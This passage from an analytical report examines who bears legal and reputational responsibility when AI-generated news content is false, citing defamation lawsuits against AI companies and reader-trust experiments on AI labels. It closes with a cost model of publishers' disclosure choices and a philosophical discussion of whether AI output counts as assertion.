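*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling on false statements by Google's AI, lists the usual elements of defamation. The statement must be damaging, refer to the person suing and cause an injury. The defendant must also have communicated it to at least one other person (known in law as publication), and that person must have understood its damaging meaning.

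Suppose an AI system drafts a report of a council meeting and falsely adds that a local builder bribed an official. The newspaper publishes it under the byline "Editorial Team", and some of the builder's customers leave. The builder can sue the newspaper, even though software chose the words, because the newspaper decided to publish them. The software itself cannot be sued because it is not a legal person.

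The use of AI matters more when a court considers fault. In most American states, a private person like the builder must show at least negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Politicians and other public figures must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or published it with "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not", whether or not the publisher felt any spite. If the publisher is a company, the person suing must show that the people responsible for the publication had this knowledge or recklessness.

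Under that rule, a senator accused of bribery by a website that publishes 200 unread articles a day might, oddly, have a weaker case than one accused by a newspaper whose editor doubted the story but ran it anyway. This is because the company's knowledge counts, not the AI's, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out. The senator's lawyers could argue that publishing unread accusations is reckless in itself. But in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) the US Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant had serious doubts about the story, and said that failing to investigate was not enough. The builder would not have this problem, since publishing an accusation of bribery that nobody has read looks plainly negligent.

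English law is harder on publishers. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026) retells the leading case, *Hulton v Jones* (1910). The Sunday Chronicle had printed a scandalous story about an "Artemus Jones" at a festival in Dieppe. A real barrister of that name sued, and several readers testified that they had believed the story was about him. The newspaper said it had made up the name and the story, but the House of Lords held that a publisher's intention does not matter. A language model could easily make the same mistake by giving an invented corrupt park official a real person's name. The fake hammock expert in the "Heat Index" summer guide had the same name as a real man who works nearby.

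An English publisher can defend itself by proving that the statement was true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The second defence would be hard to use for an AI-written accusation that nobody had checked. The person suing must show serious harm to their reputation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) suggests this may be difficult if only a few people saw an AI's answer and knew it might be wrong. Serious harm should be easier to show for a newspaper article, which has more readers and usually gives them no reason to doubt it.

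False quotations are often not defamatory. The invented quotation from the law professor Elaine Sutherland was close to her real views, so it probably did not damage her reputation. The US Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that deliberately changing a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. The New York Times's false quotation from Pierre Poilievre did alter the meaning, but he is a public figure, and the newspaper's note suggests that the reporter failed to check the quotation rather than published it despite doubts.

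### Is it negligent to trust a tool that makes things up?

Newsrooms now know that language models hallucinate, so a lawyer could argue that using one without checking its output is negligent. A Georgia court rejected a broad version of this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge found no case holding a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", according to the order quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. She reasoned that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, and that it could not then operate ChatGPT at all.

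This reasoning protects a newspaper less than it protects OpenAI. A newspaper can have someone read each article and call the person it accuses, whereas nobody at OpenAI can read every answer before a user does. A court can also get some idea of what reasonable care involves from newsroom codes. A newspaper with a rule like the Associated Press's, which treats AI output as unvetted source material, would have trouble explaining why it published that output unchecked.

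A detector's warning is weaker evidence, because it concerns who wrote the article, not whether it is true. It is still relevant, since Russell and colleagues found false claims far more often in the articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. If an editor sees such a warning on a story accusing a private person of theft and publishes it without asking the writer for evidence, that could help establish negligence, because the editor ignored a good reason to check. It would probably not establish actual malice unless the warning had made the editor doubt the accusation. Newspapers should also check articles that the detector clears, since human writers fabricate claims too.

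A specific complaint is strong evidence that a publisher knew of an error. After Emily Bell or Scott Shambaugh has written to say that a quotation is false, the publisher can hardly repeat it and plead ignorance. American courts generally judge a publisher's fault at the time of publication, so a complaint about an old article may come too late to prove what its editor knew. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a company that has received a complaint may publish the same falsehood again, already knowing about the problem. This has become important in the cases against Google.

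### Bought copy and readers' posts

A newspaper that repeats someone else's libel can be liable for it, so buying an article from a supplier does not remove the risk. But many American states protect a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's story without changing it or having reason to doubt it. Courts developed this "wire-service defence" in the 1930s, when no local paper could have checked reports from across the country. If "Heat Index" had libelled somebody, the Chicago Sun-Times might well have tried this defence. King Features could not have used it, because it had commissioned the guide itself. The defence makes less sense for a summer supplement than for urgent foreign news, because a newspaper has weeks to read a supplement before printing it.

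In an Irish case, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued both BNN Breaking, a site that produced AI-assisted news, and Microsoft, which distributed it. BNN had put his photograph on a story about somebody else's trial, and Microsoft's news portal MSN carried the article to a much larger audience.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, such as posts by users. Daily Kos could rely on it if one of the "Ervin B. Hoskins" posts on its community platform had libelled someone, because its staff neither wrote nor reviewed them. Section 230 does not protect a newspaper from liability for articles by its own staff, and it does not cover print at all.

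Liability for commissioned articles is less clear. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court held that Section 230 protected AOL, an internet company, from a libel suit over a gossip column, even though AOL had paid the columnist. A news site that published a freelancer's AI-written column online without changes might claim the same protection. It would have more difficulty arguing that its own AI-written reports came from the company that made the model, because the site would have chosen the topic, given the model its instructions and published the result as its own.

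Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from liability for content their systems generate. The law protects a search engine that shows a sentence from another website because that website provided the information. When a chatbot composes a new sentence accusing someone of a crime, it is hard to say who other than the AI company provided it. In the Delaware case, Google asked the judge to dismiss the claim on other grounds, so she did not rule on whether Section 230 applies.

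### Suing the company behind the model

Mark Walters, an American radio host, was the first to get a ruling. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation, and it falsely said that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money. The journalist did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, the ABA Journal reported. She found that a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had seen several warnings and had previously received what he called "flat-out fictional responses". She also found neither negligence nor actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage and had never asked OpenAI for a correction. If the journalist had published the accusation, Walters would have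 had a much stronger case, mainly against the journalist and his outlet.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its AI falsely claimed that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. By then, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

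Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements from August to October 2025, many of which falsely accused him of sexual assault or other crimes. Google does not claim that any of them were true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware law required her to ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. His most useful evidence is probably two letters that he says Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, just before the first of the 22 statements. The letters might establish actual malice if they identified the false claims and reached people who could have stopped those claims. Judge Adams had not seen the letters, and she deferred the question of who at Google was responsible for the AI's output.

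Starbuck also relies on the AI's statements about itself. It allegedly told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the AI on these points and disbelieve it on everything else. The objection is fair, because a chatbot that invents crimes could also invent claims about its own design and use. Judge Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles it out as an unusual way to prove actual malice.

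*Keene v. Google* concerns AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. James Keene, an author who once gathered evidence for the FBI inside a prison, alleges that the summaries falsely stated he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. They linked to a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Google argued that it warns users about mistakes and that they could have followed the link. Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the claim proceed on September 14, 2026, in a decision excerpted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He distinguished *Walters*, reasoning that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts and that a cited source makes further research seem unnecessary. He could not yet settle whether the warning had appeared, which the parties disputed.

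Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new version of his complaint on October 14. He alleges that Google privately apologised in 2025 but that its summaries were still making false claims about him in late September 2026. As a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice, so he needs to show that Google knew about the problem. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently $250 million later in it.

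Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract as a result. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company appears not to be a public figure, in which case it would not have to prove actual malice, and that it seems to have evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. He did not consider whether Google had libelled the company.

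A Munich court ruled in 2026 that an AI Overview was Google's own "self-contained statement". It ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about the companies that had sued and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google planned to appeal, according to Connor, reporting for the broadcaster DW. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that a similar answer had appeared even after the companies sent Google a formal legal warning. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that a second German court has since taken the same view of AI answers. German courts can order someone to stop making a false claim without proof of fault, which may suit many victims better than years of argument about what Google's employees knew.

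None of these rulings concerns an article in a news outlet, but some of the reasoning would apply to one. If a search user may take a summary as fact, a newspaper reader surely may too. Google pointed to its warnings in two American cases and still failed to get them dismissed, which suggests that a label saying "AI may make mistakes" would not reliably protect a newspaper. The newspaper would also find it hard to recover the money from the AI company, because developers' standard terms usually tell customers to check the output, and a newspaper that got sued would often have failed to do so.

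### Harms without a libel

Defamation law protects reputations, and many AI errors do not damage anyone's. Nobody could sue for defamation merely because readers had searched in vain for the ten invented books in "Heat Index". Nor could anyone sue over "Dr. Katherine Chen", a fictitious NASA engineer, unless a real person with that name and profession came forward.

Bad advice can do much more harm than an invented novel, but readers who follow it have few remedies. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, so a publisher whose own system generates advice about mushrooms, medicines or pensions may be in a weaker position. The court's concern that such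 lawsuits would discourage people from publishing would still apply.

Consumer protection law can apply to some of this content when the publisher is selling something. In Britain, for example, companies may not use editorial content to promote a product without making clear that someone has paid for the promotion. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking rules of this kind. Such rules would apply much more readily to a casino guide that hides the casino's payments than to a muddled report of a football match.

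People whose names appear on articles they did not write have other options. British copyright law gives them a right not to have work falsely attributed to them. The politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case under it in 1998, after the Evening Standard ran a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The former reporters whose names appeared on new stories at centraljersey.com cannot use that law, because the site is American. Most American states restrict the commercial use of someone's name, but often make exceptions for news. Ben Touati used data-protection law against Clickout instead. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the journalist Julia Angwin has brought a class action against Grammarly, which makes writing software, for using her name and those of dozens of other journalists to suggest that they had contributed their editing skills.

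Publishers can turn to contract law. Joshua King, the editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, said that Victoria Goldiee's apparently fabricated quotations breached the author's contract. Science is trying to recover the £1,000 it paid the person posing as Caroline Williams. Freelance contracts often also require the writer to cover the publisher's losses if an article leads to a lawsuit, but a publisher can't collect from an invented person and can recover little from a badly paid freelancer.

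### Who has borne the cost so far

The table covers ten cases, mostly from Tobitt's list. It includes only the consequences that somebody has made public.

| Case | Who was hit hardest | Consequence | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat Index" summer guide | Freelancer | King Features ended its relationship with him | The Sun-Times removed the guide from its digital edition and changed its rules |
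| False quotation in Ars Technica | Staff reporter | Dismissal | Retracted the story and apologised |
| Borrowed passages in a New York Times review | Freelancer | The newspaper stopped using him | Added a note |
| Invented expert comments in Berlingske | Journalist | Suspension | Cut seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations |
| Peter Vandermeersch's blog | Vandermeersch | Suspension from his fellowship at Mediahuis | He apologised on the blog, which was his own |
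| Poilievre quotation in The New York Times | Reporter | Blame in the editors' note, but no announced penalty | Corrected the article |
| Product reviews in Sports Illustrated | Supplier | AdVon lost the partnership | Removed the reviews |
| Personal finance articles at CNET | Publisher | Public embarrassment | Corrected 41 of 77 articles and paused the tool |
| Impostor in Science | Publisher and the real Caroline Williams | A £1,000 fee and damage to her reputation | Removed the article |
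| Brown Brothers Media | Publisher | Google apparently suppressed its sites, and it reportedly stopped publishing | Began removing or correcting articles |

In five of the ten cases, the person who had used AI lost work or was suspended. All five were real people with a position to lose, which an invented author does not have. No editor in the table is known to have lost a job, though some editors elsewhere have accepted blame. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press told readers that "the mistake was mine" after he published a column by a fake author. Established publishers mostly had to make corrections and apologise, and no AI company is known to have paid anything in any of the ten cases.

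A reporter who invents a quotation, even by accident, can reasonably face a penalty. But in the "Heat Index" case, the penalty seems to have fallen disproportionately on one person. King Features dropped Marco Buscaglia, although nobody at three organisations had caught his errors. A libel suit would distribute the cost differently, because plaintiffs usually pursue the publisher, which has more money and insurance.

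These cases are not a representative sample. Each became public because someone noticed the problem and a journalist chose to report it, so famous titles and dramatic punishments are overrepresented. Newspapers may discipline staff or settle complaints privately, and a content site can delete an article without telling anyone. The table therefore probably overstates how often anyone is penalised. Most of the American newspaper articles that Pangram flagged in 2025 presumably had no consequences for their writers or publishers.

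## How do readers react to AI labels, and does their reaction reward hiding AI use?

When critics exposed undisclosed AI use, established publishers mostly corrected the article and apologised. Whether hiding AI use makes commercial sense also depends on how readers react to AI labels.

### What people say they want

Most people want to know when AI has been used. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident that they could, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. Toff and Simon's *Or they could just not use it?* asked Americans about news, and more than 80% said outlets should tell readers when they had used AI. Most of the rest did not need to know as long as outlets "stand by their reporting". The EU took roughly the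 same position when it exempted reviewed articles.

People are also wary of AI-written news itself. In August and September 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026), in *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI news with some human oversight, and 67% with news made entirely by people. The Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) also asked about news led by journalists with some help from AI, and found that 43% were comfortable with it, compared with 21% when AI did most of the work under human oversight. Readers therefore seem to care more about who leads the work than about whether someone checks it afterwards. This weakens the case for a rule that lets publishers omit the label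 because an editor has checked the text.

Comfort also depends on the task. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with AI translation, but only 19% with artificial presenters or authors. In *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that discomfort in 2026 was especially high for commentary and opinion.

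These attitudes have hardly changed while the use of AI has grown quickly. Nielsen, a co-author of the Reuters Institute surveys, describes them as relatively settled. Still, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of the people who used AI for news in the nine-country survey trusted its answers. In Pew's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025), reactions to learning that AI had been involved were more negative than positive in all seven situations described, one of them a news article, but many people expressed no opinion either way.

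Most readers have also had little experience with AI labels. Only 24% of people in the nine-country survey recalled seeing one in the previous week. Their survey answers about labels may therefore poorly predict how they react when they see one, so experiments are more useful.

### Trust in the article and trust in the outlet

Toff and Simon gave 1,483 Americans one of three articles that a commercial AI system had written, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Half the participants saw a notice that AI had generated the article. Half, assigned independently of the notice, saw a list of the news reports it was based on. Each article carried the name of a made-up outlet, "Intelligent Press".

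The AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with how much readers vary. A random reader who saw the label would be less trusting than a random reader who didn't about 55% of the time. The true effect may be a little larger, because the outlet's name could have made some people in the unlabelled group think of AI. Nearly a fifth of those in that group who left a comment mentioned AI.

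Readers who saw the AI label and readers who did not rated the same article about equally accurate and fair, but those who saw the label thought less of the organisation that published it.

The loss was greatest among people who initially trusted the news most, and did not occur among those who did not trust it at all. It also appeared only among participants who knew more about how journalists work. They may have better understood what reporters do that language models do not, such as calling the people in the story. The finding is awkward for serious newspapers, whose subscribers are likely to be trusting and well informed. However, the sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the country.

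In two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline as false. Readers have little else to judge a headline by, which probably explains why the label affected belief in the claim itself here but not in Toff and Simon's full articles.

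*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises other experiments, most of which had similar results. In one, readers found labelled news posts less credible whatever the subject, but their willingness to share fell only for political posts. The evidence on whether subject matters is inconsistent. Toff and Simon found little difference between their three topics, but had too few participants per topic to be sure. Prajod and colleagues found that a long label reduced trust in lifestyle articles but did not affect trust in political ones.

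Most of these experiments used invented outlets, so participants had no earlier experience of the outlet to weigh against the label. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research that instead tested disclosures in real stories, with 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The disclosures both helped and hurt trust. Many people judged the newsrooms' use of AI by how they already felt about AI in general, and a one-sentence label is unlikely to change those feelings.

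Some of the loss of trust is reasonable. Russell and colleagues found that AI-written newspaper articles seem to contain false claims more often, so a reader who knows only that AI wrote an article has good reason to be more careful. But the reaction goes too far when readers also mark down true, human-written headlines labeled as AI-generated, as Altay and Gilardi found.

### Would readers still pay?

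A small fall in trust may not matter to a publisher if people keep reading and subscribing. Prajod and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, with 34 people in the final analysis. Participants read three sets of four short articles, each set supposedly from a different outlet. All the articles were produced with ChatGPT from real news stories. The first set had no labels. In the other two, one group saw a single line about AI and the other saw a paragraph explaining which steps had involved it. After each set, participants decided whether to subscribe.

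| Label | Would subscribe | Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | Articles whose source they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.9 | 31% |
| One line | 44% | 10.3 | 42% |
| Detailed paragraph | 28% | 9.9 | 46% |

The trust scores were nearly the same, but far fewer people wanted to subscribe to an outlet that used the detailed label. When that label explained that AI had written most of the text, only four of 18 people would subscribe. One participant saw no reason to pay for an outlet that made most of its articles with AI, because "I can just get the news myself". That complaint is more about value than honesty, since a reader can trust an outlet and still not pay for articles a chatbot could produce.

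The size of the drop is uncertain. Every participant read the unlabelled articles first, so some may have become more critical or more bored by the time they saw a label. Most were students or staff at one research campus, and nobody spent any money. The researchers also excluded six people who had not noticed or read at least one of the labels, despite instructions to do so. Without such instructions, more readers would miss the label in ordinary use, and its effect on subscriptions would be weaker.

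Labels also led people to check sources more often. When explaining why, participants mentioned interest in the subject slightly more often than trust.

### Do sources or human review soften the loss?

In Toff and Simon's experiment, the AI label reduced trust mainly when the article came without a list of sources. The list made little difference to trust in unlabelled articles, so it seems to have eased doubts that the label raised. Readers could see where the claims came from and check them without relying on the AI.

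This is the most useful finding for an honest publisher, but it has limits. The articles were rewritten from existing news reports, so listing the sources was easy. A reporter who relies on original interviews has fewer links to offer and may need to keep some sources anonymous. Language models can also invent references, so an unchecked list could reassure readers without good reason.

The evidence on human review is less encouraging. Altay and Gilardi attributed the bad reaction to readers' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines without supervision, which implies that mentioning supervision should help. But in the study by Prajod and colleagues, the detailed labels discouraged subscriptions most, even though they said that journalists had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Those labels also described what the AI had done in much more detail, so the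 study cannot separate the two effects. A better test would add one sentence about human review to a short label and change nothing else. The surveys suggest that the benefit would be modest, since human oversight raised comfort only from 12% to 19% in 2026.

Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed label, even though it was the one that most discouraged people from subscribing. Readers may want to know how AI was used and still be put off by what they learn. A publisher therefore cannot assume that giving readers the label they ask for will win their loyalty.

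*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) appears to draw on the same experiment and proposes alternatives, including a short label that readers can open for more detail, information about the outlet as a whole, and a "no AI" label for articles written entirely by people. The short label would be easy to add and seems worth trying. A "no AI" label could reward outlets that still pay for human writing, but only if readers believed it, and an outlet that hides its use of AI would have a strong reason to add one too.

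### When hidden use comes out

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, offers some of the most relevant evidence on exposure, although its subjects were mostly people at work, not newspapers. Across 13 experiments, participants consistently placed less trust in professors, analysts, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing about it. In the last experiment, however, people lost more trust when someone else revealed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves.

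That supports the usual advice to disclose AI use before a critic finds out. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody ever finds out. If exposure were twice as damaging as disclosure, anyone who thought the chance of exposure was below 50% would still expect less damage from hiding AI use.

Publishers exposed for undisclosed AI use have fared very differently. Brown Brothers Media reportedly stopped publishing, whereas Esports Insider recovered from its Google penalty. Neither outcome shows how much trust readers lost, because Google's decisions seem to have mattered more than readers' decisions.

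### The publisher's calculation

In a simple model, a publisher is deciding whether to disclose AI use in AI-written articles that ought to carry a label. Labelling them for a year costs the publisher d in lost readers and subscriptions. If it hides the AI use and someone exposes it, the publisher loses L. The chance of exposure during the year is q, so the expected cost of hiding is qL. Hiding is therefore cheaper than labelling when q is less than d/L.

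If d is €5,000 and L is €50,000, hiding AI use pays when the chance of exposure is below 10%. The table gives d and L in thousands of euros and starts with a 5% chance of exposure. The numbers in both this example and the table are illustrative.

| Situation | d | L | q | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | Hiding, by 2.5 |
| Shared detectors double the chance of exposure | 5 | 50 | 10% | 5 | Neither |
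| A fine doubles the loss | 5 | 100 | 5% | 5 | Neither |
| Both | 5 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Labelling, by 5 |
| Both, but a broad label doubles the cost of disclosure | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Neither |
| Starting point, with a source list that lowers the cost of disclosure | 2 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | Labelling, by 0.5 |

The expected penalty for hiding AI use is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty if caught. In the example, doubling either one only makes the publisher indifferent between hiding and disclosing, whereas doubling both quadruples the expected penalty. A large fine does little if publishers are unlikely to be caught, and so does a good detector if exposure leads only to an apology. The extra €50,000 in the example is within the EU's limit for a publisher with a turnover of €2 million.

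Shared watermark detectors would raise q, though the AI companies currently let only selected organisations use them. The increase would mostly affect careless publishers, because a publisher that wants to keep hiding its AI use can switch to a model without a watermark.

A broad label that covers both a spelling check and a fully generated article raises d for a newspaper that has used AI lightly, because readers may assume that a machine did everything, as they did in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. The same label may lower d for a site that generates all its articles, because careful newspapers now carry it too and it no longer distinguishes the site from them. A rule meant to make everyone more open could therefore penalize the outlets with the least to hide and protect the others. Separate labels for edited and generated text would avoid much of this problem if publishers chose between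 them honestly.

The scenario in the last row of the table requires no new detector or fine. If a list of sources sufficiently reduces what a publisher loses by labelling AI use, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make honesty the better choice. Toff and Simon's results give some reason to think this could work for rewritten news.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The experiments support the assumption that labelling AI use hurts publishers, but they do not show how much. Toff and Simon measured trust on a scale, and participants in the other study made hypothetical subscription decisions. The harm probably also varies with the audience. It may be close to nothing for a site whose visitors arrive from a search engine, read one page and never look at the site's name. It should be greater for a newspaper with loyal subscribers, which also has more to lose if it is caught hiding AI use.

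The loss from exposure, L, varies even more. If L is smaller than d, a publisher does better by hiding AI use than by disclosing it, even when exposure is certain. This is roughly true of a publisher that can delete an invented author, rename the site and carry on. Better detection alone will not change that publisher's behaviour. That would take a penalty that follows the owner from one site to the next, or a search engine that stops sending the publisher readers.

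The model treats the chance of exposure as fixed, although it grows with the number of articles. If each article independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the practice, the chance of exposure is about 10% after 100 articles and 63% after 1,000. The risk should therefore be greater for large content networks than for a newspaper with an occasional AI-written column. But a site earns income before it is exposed, and the delay can be long enough to earn back its costs. The oldest of the essays that Business Insider removed had been online for more than a year.

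Often the writer, rather than the publisher, decides whether to disclose AI use. Marco Buscaglia and Alex Preston used AI without telling their editors, so the relevant losses were their own. A freelancer whose editor bans AI can lose the whole fee by admitting to it. A strict ban therefore increases what writers lose by disclosing (d) and gives them more reason to hide AI use, unless it also makes discovery more likely. An editor who accepts some AI use and asks what the writer did with it is more likely to get a truthful answer.

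In the model, an article loses no trust for lacking a label, and for now that is nearly true. In the 2025 survey, about 15% of people said they often or always suspected that news outlets had used AI without labelling it, although 51% thought the news media in general used AI often or always. If suspicion spread, unlabelled articles would lose some trust anyway, so outlets would have less to lose by labelling. But once readers are used to seeing labels, they may assume that an article without one is human work, which would give outlets more to gain from hiding AI use.

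Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclosed AI use, which fits the model's prediction that undisclosed use should be common where detection is rare and penalties are light. But disclosure would also be rare if most editors had never thought about labels or did not know their writers were using AI. Few of those newspapers had a public AI policy, so neglect probably explains much of the nondisclosure.

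### Costs that fall on other people

An outlet that hides its use of AI does not bear all the damage when the truth comes out. Suppose a scandal also costs other newspapers a total of €50,000 because some readers stop trusting any newspaper. In the starting example, hiding AI use saves the publisher an expected €2,500 a year and costs its competitors the same amount, not counting the harm to readers who believed a false article. The publisher has no reason to consider its competitors' losses, so it will hide AI use more often than is good for journalism as a whole.

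The extent of this damage is uncertain because the surveys address it only indirectly. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026 and declined in 29 of 48 markets, but many other things could have caused that. Simon and colleagues connect pessimism about the news media's use of AI with a belief that the media are dishonest, and a case of hidden AI use would seem to confirm that belief. But 43% of people in the 2025 survey expected large differences in how responsibly outlets would use AI, compared with 28% who expected small ones. Readers who expect such differences may blame only the offender, or move to a competitor that checks its work. A local paper that few people know well is probably more exposed to general suspicion than a famous one.

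The damage may also be greatest among readers who already trusted the news. Only a third of people in the 2025 survey thought journalists regularly checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among those who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. A scandal like "Heat Index", in which nobody had checked the reading list, mostly confirms what the distrustful group already believed.

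False accusations also harm honest writers. Anything that encourages people to look for hidden AI use will produce some, and they can outnumber the correct accusations if most articles are human work. A careful editor with a good detector would make few such mistakes, but angry readers on social media might make many.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent against hiding AI use. A writer deciding whether to use AI secretly compares the risk of being accused with and without it. If the risk is, say, 10% with AI and 2% without it, only the eight-percentage-point difference discourages secret use. And if most accusations turn out to be wrong, people will start to ignore the correct ones, so a guilty publisher will lose less when exposed.

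Raising penalties makes this worse unless accusations also become more accurate, because the higher penalties also fall on innocent writers who cannot prove their innocence, like Sally McGraw. An editor can reduce the risk by asking for notes, drafts and the sources of particular claims before naming anyone. This takes longer than running a detector, but it gives an honest writer a chance to answer and may reveal a false quotation, whether or not AI produced it.

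## Can a claim made by an AI system be held to account?

An editor who asks a writer suspected of using AI for notes and sources assumes that people who state something as fact should be ready to defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, as opposed to asking, wishing or ordering. Many philosophers think that readiness to defend the claim is also part of what an assertion is. If they are right, an AI-written sentence that nobody will defend may look like an assertion without being one.

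### What a speaker takes on

Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two theories of what a speaker takes on by asserting something. The older one comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote about it in the early 1900s. Peirce modeled assertion on the affidavit, a sworn statement whose signer can be punished if it is false. He thought everyday assertions work the same way, because a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses some of "his reputation for veracity". Nobody spells out this penalty, but Peirce considered it no smaller for that. Listeners therefore have a reason to believe what they hear, because people seldom risk a penalty for something they doubt.

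Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, emphasized reasons in his article *Asserting* (1983). On his account, people who assert something license others to repeat it and undertake to justify it if someone challenges them. Shapiro explains that this undertaking requires a speaker who faces a fair challenge to support the claim, show that the challenge fails, or retract the claim. The duty lasts until the speaker retracts.

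News is useful because it entitles readers to repeat its claims. If someone tells a neighbour that the council has raised parking charges and the neighbour asks how they know, they can point to the newspaper, which must then be able to support the claim. "Margaux Blanchard" appeared to give readers the same entitlement, but ignored Jacob Furedi's request for evidence.

A speaker can accept a penalty for being wrong without giving reasons for the claim. Shapiro imagines a detective who says, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." The detective has taken a risk, but can still answer a request for evidence with "Just wait and you'll see." Shapiro therefore prefers Brandom's account. A newspaper with good libel insurance and nobody to deal with complaints would be much like the detective. It would pay for its mistakes without ever explaining them, and readers need it to do both.

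In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from treating the speaker's words as evidence. A wet umbrella is evidence of rain whether or not its owner meant to communicate anything. If the owner says that it is raining, they openly take responsibility for the truth of the statement, and Moran thinks this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it. It also gives the listener a right to complain if the statement is false. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who changes their plans because a friend says a store closes early. If the store turns out to be open, they can reproach the friend. They could hardly reproach a dark shop window that had given them the same impression.

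One objection is that taking responsibility for a claim does not make it true. A speaker can be sincere, confident and often wrong, so the listener still needs some evidence that this speaker is usually right. Moran's distinction still helps to explain why an invented author can wrong readers even when the article is accurate, because the readers relied on an assurance that the invented author could not give.

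### Do AI systems assert anything?

The answer depends a good deal on the theory of assertion. For the German logician Gottlob Frege, an assertion was the outward sign of a judgement that something is true, so the question is whether a language model judges anything. On Peirce's or Brandom's view, the question is whether the model can bear a penalty or a duty. Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that AI output satisfies different theories to different degrees, which would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about whether AI makes assertions.

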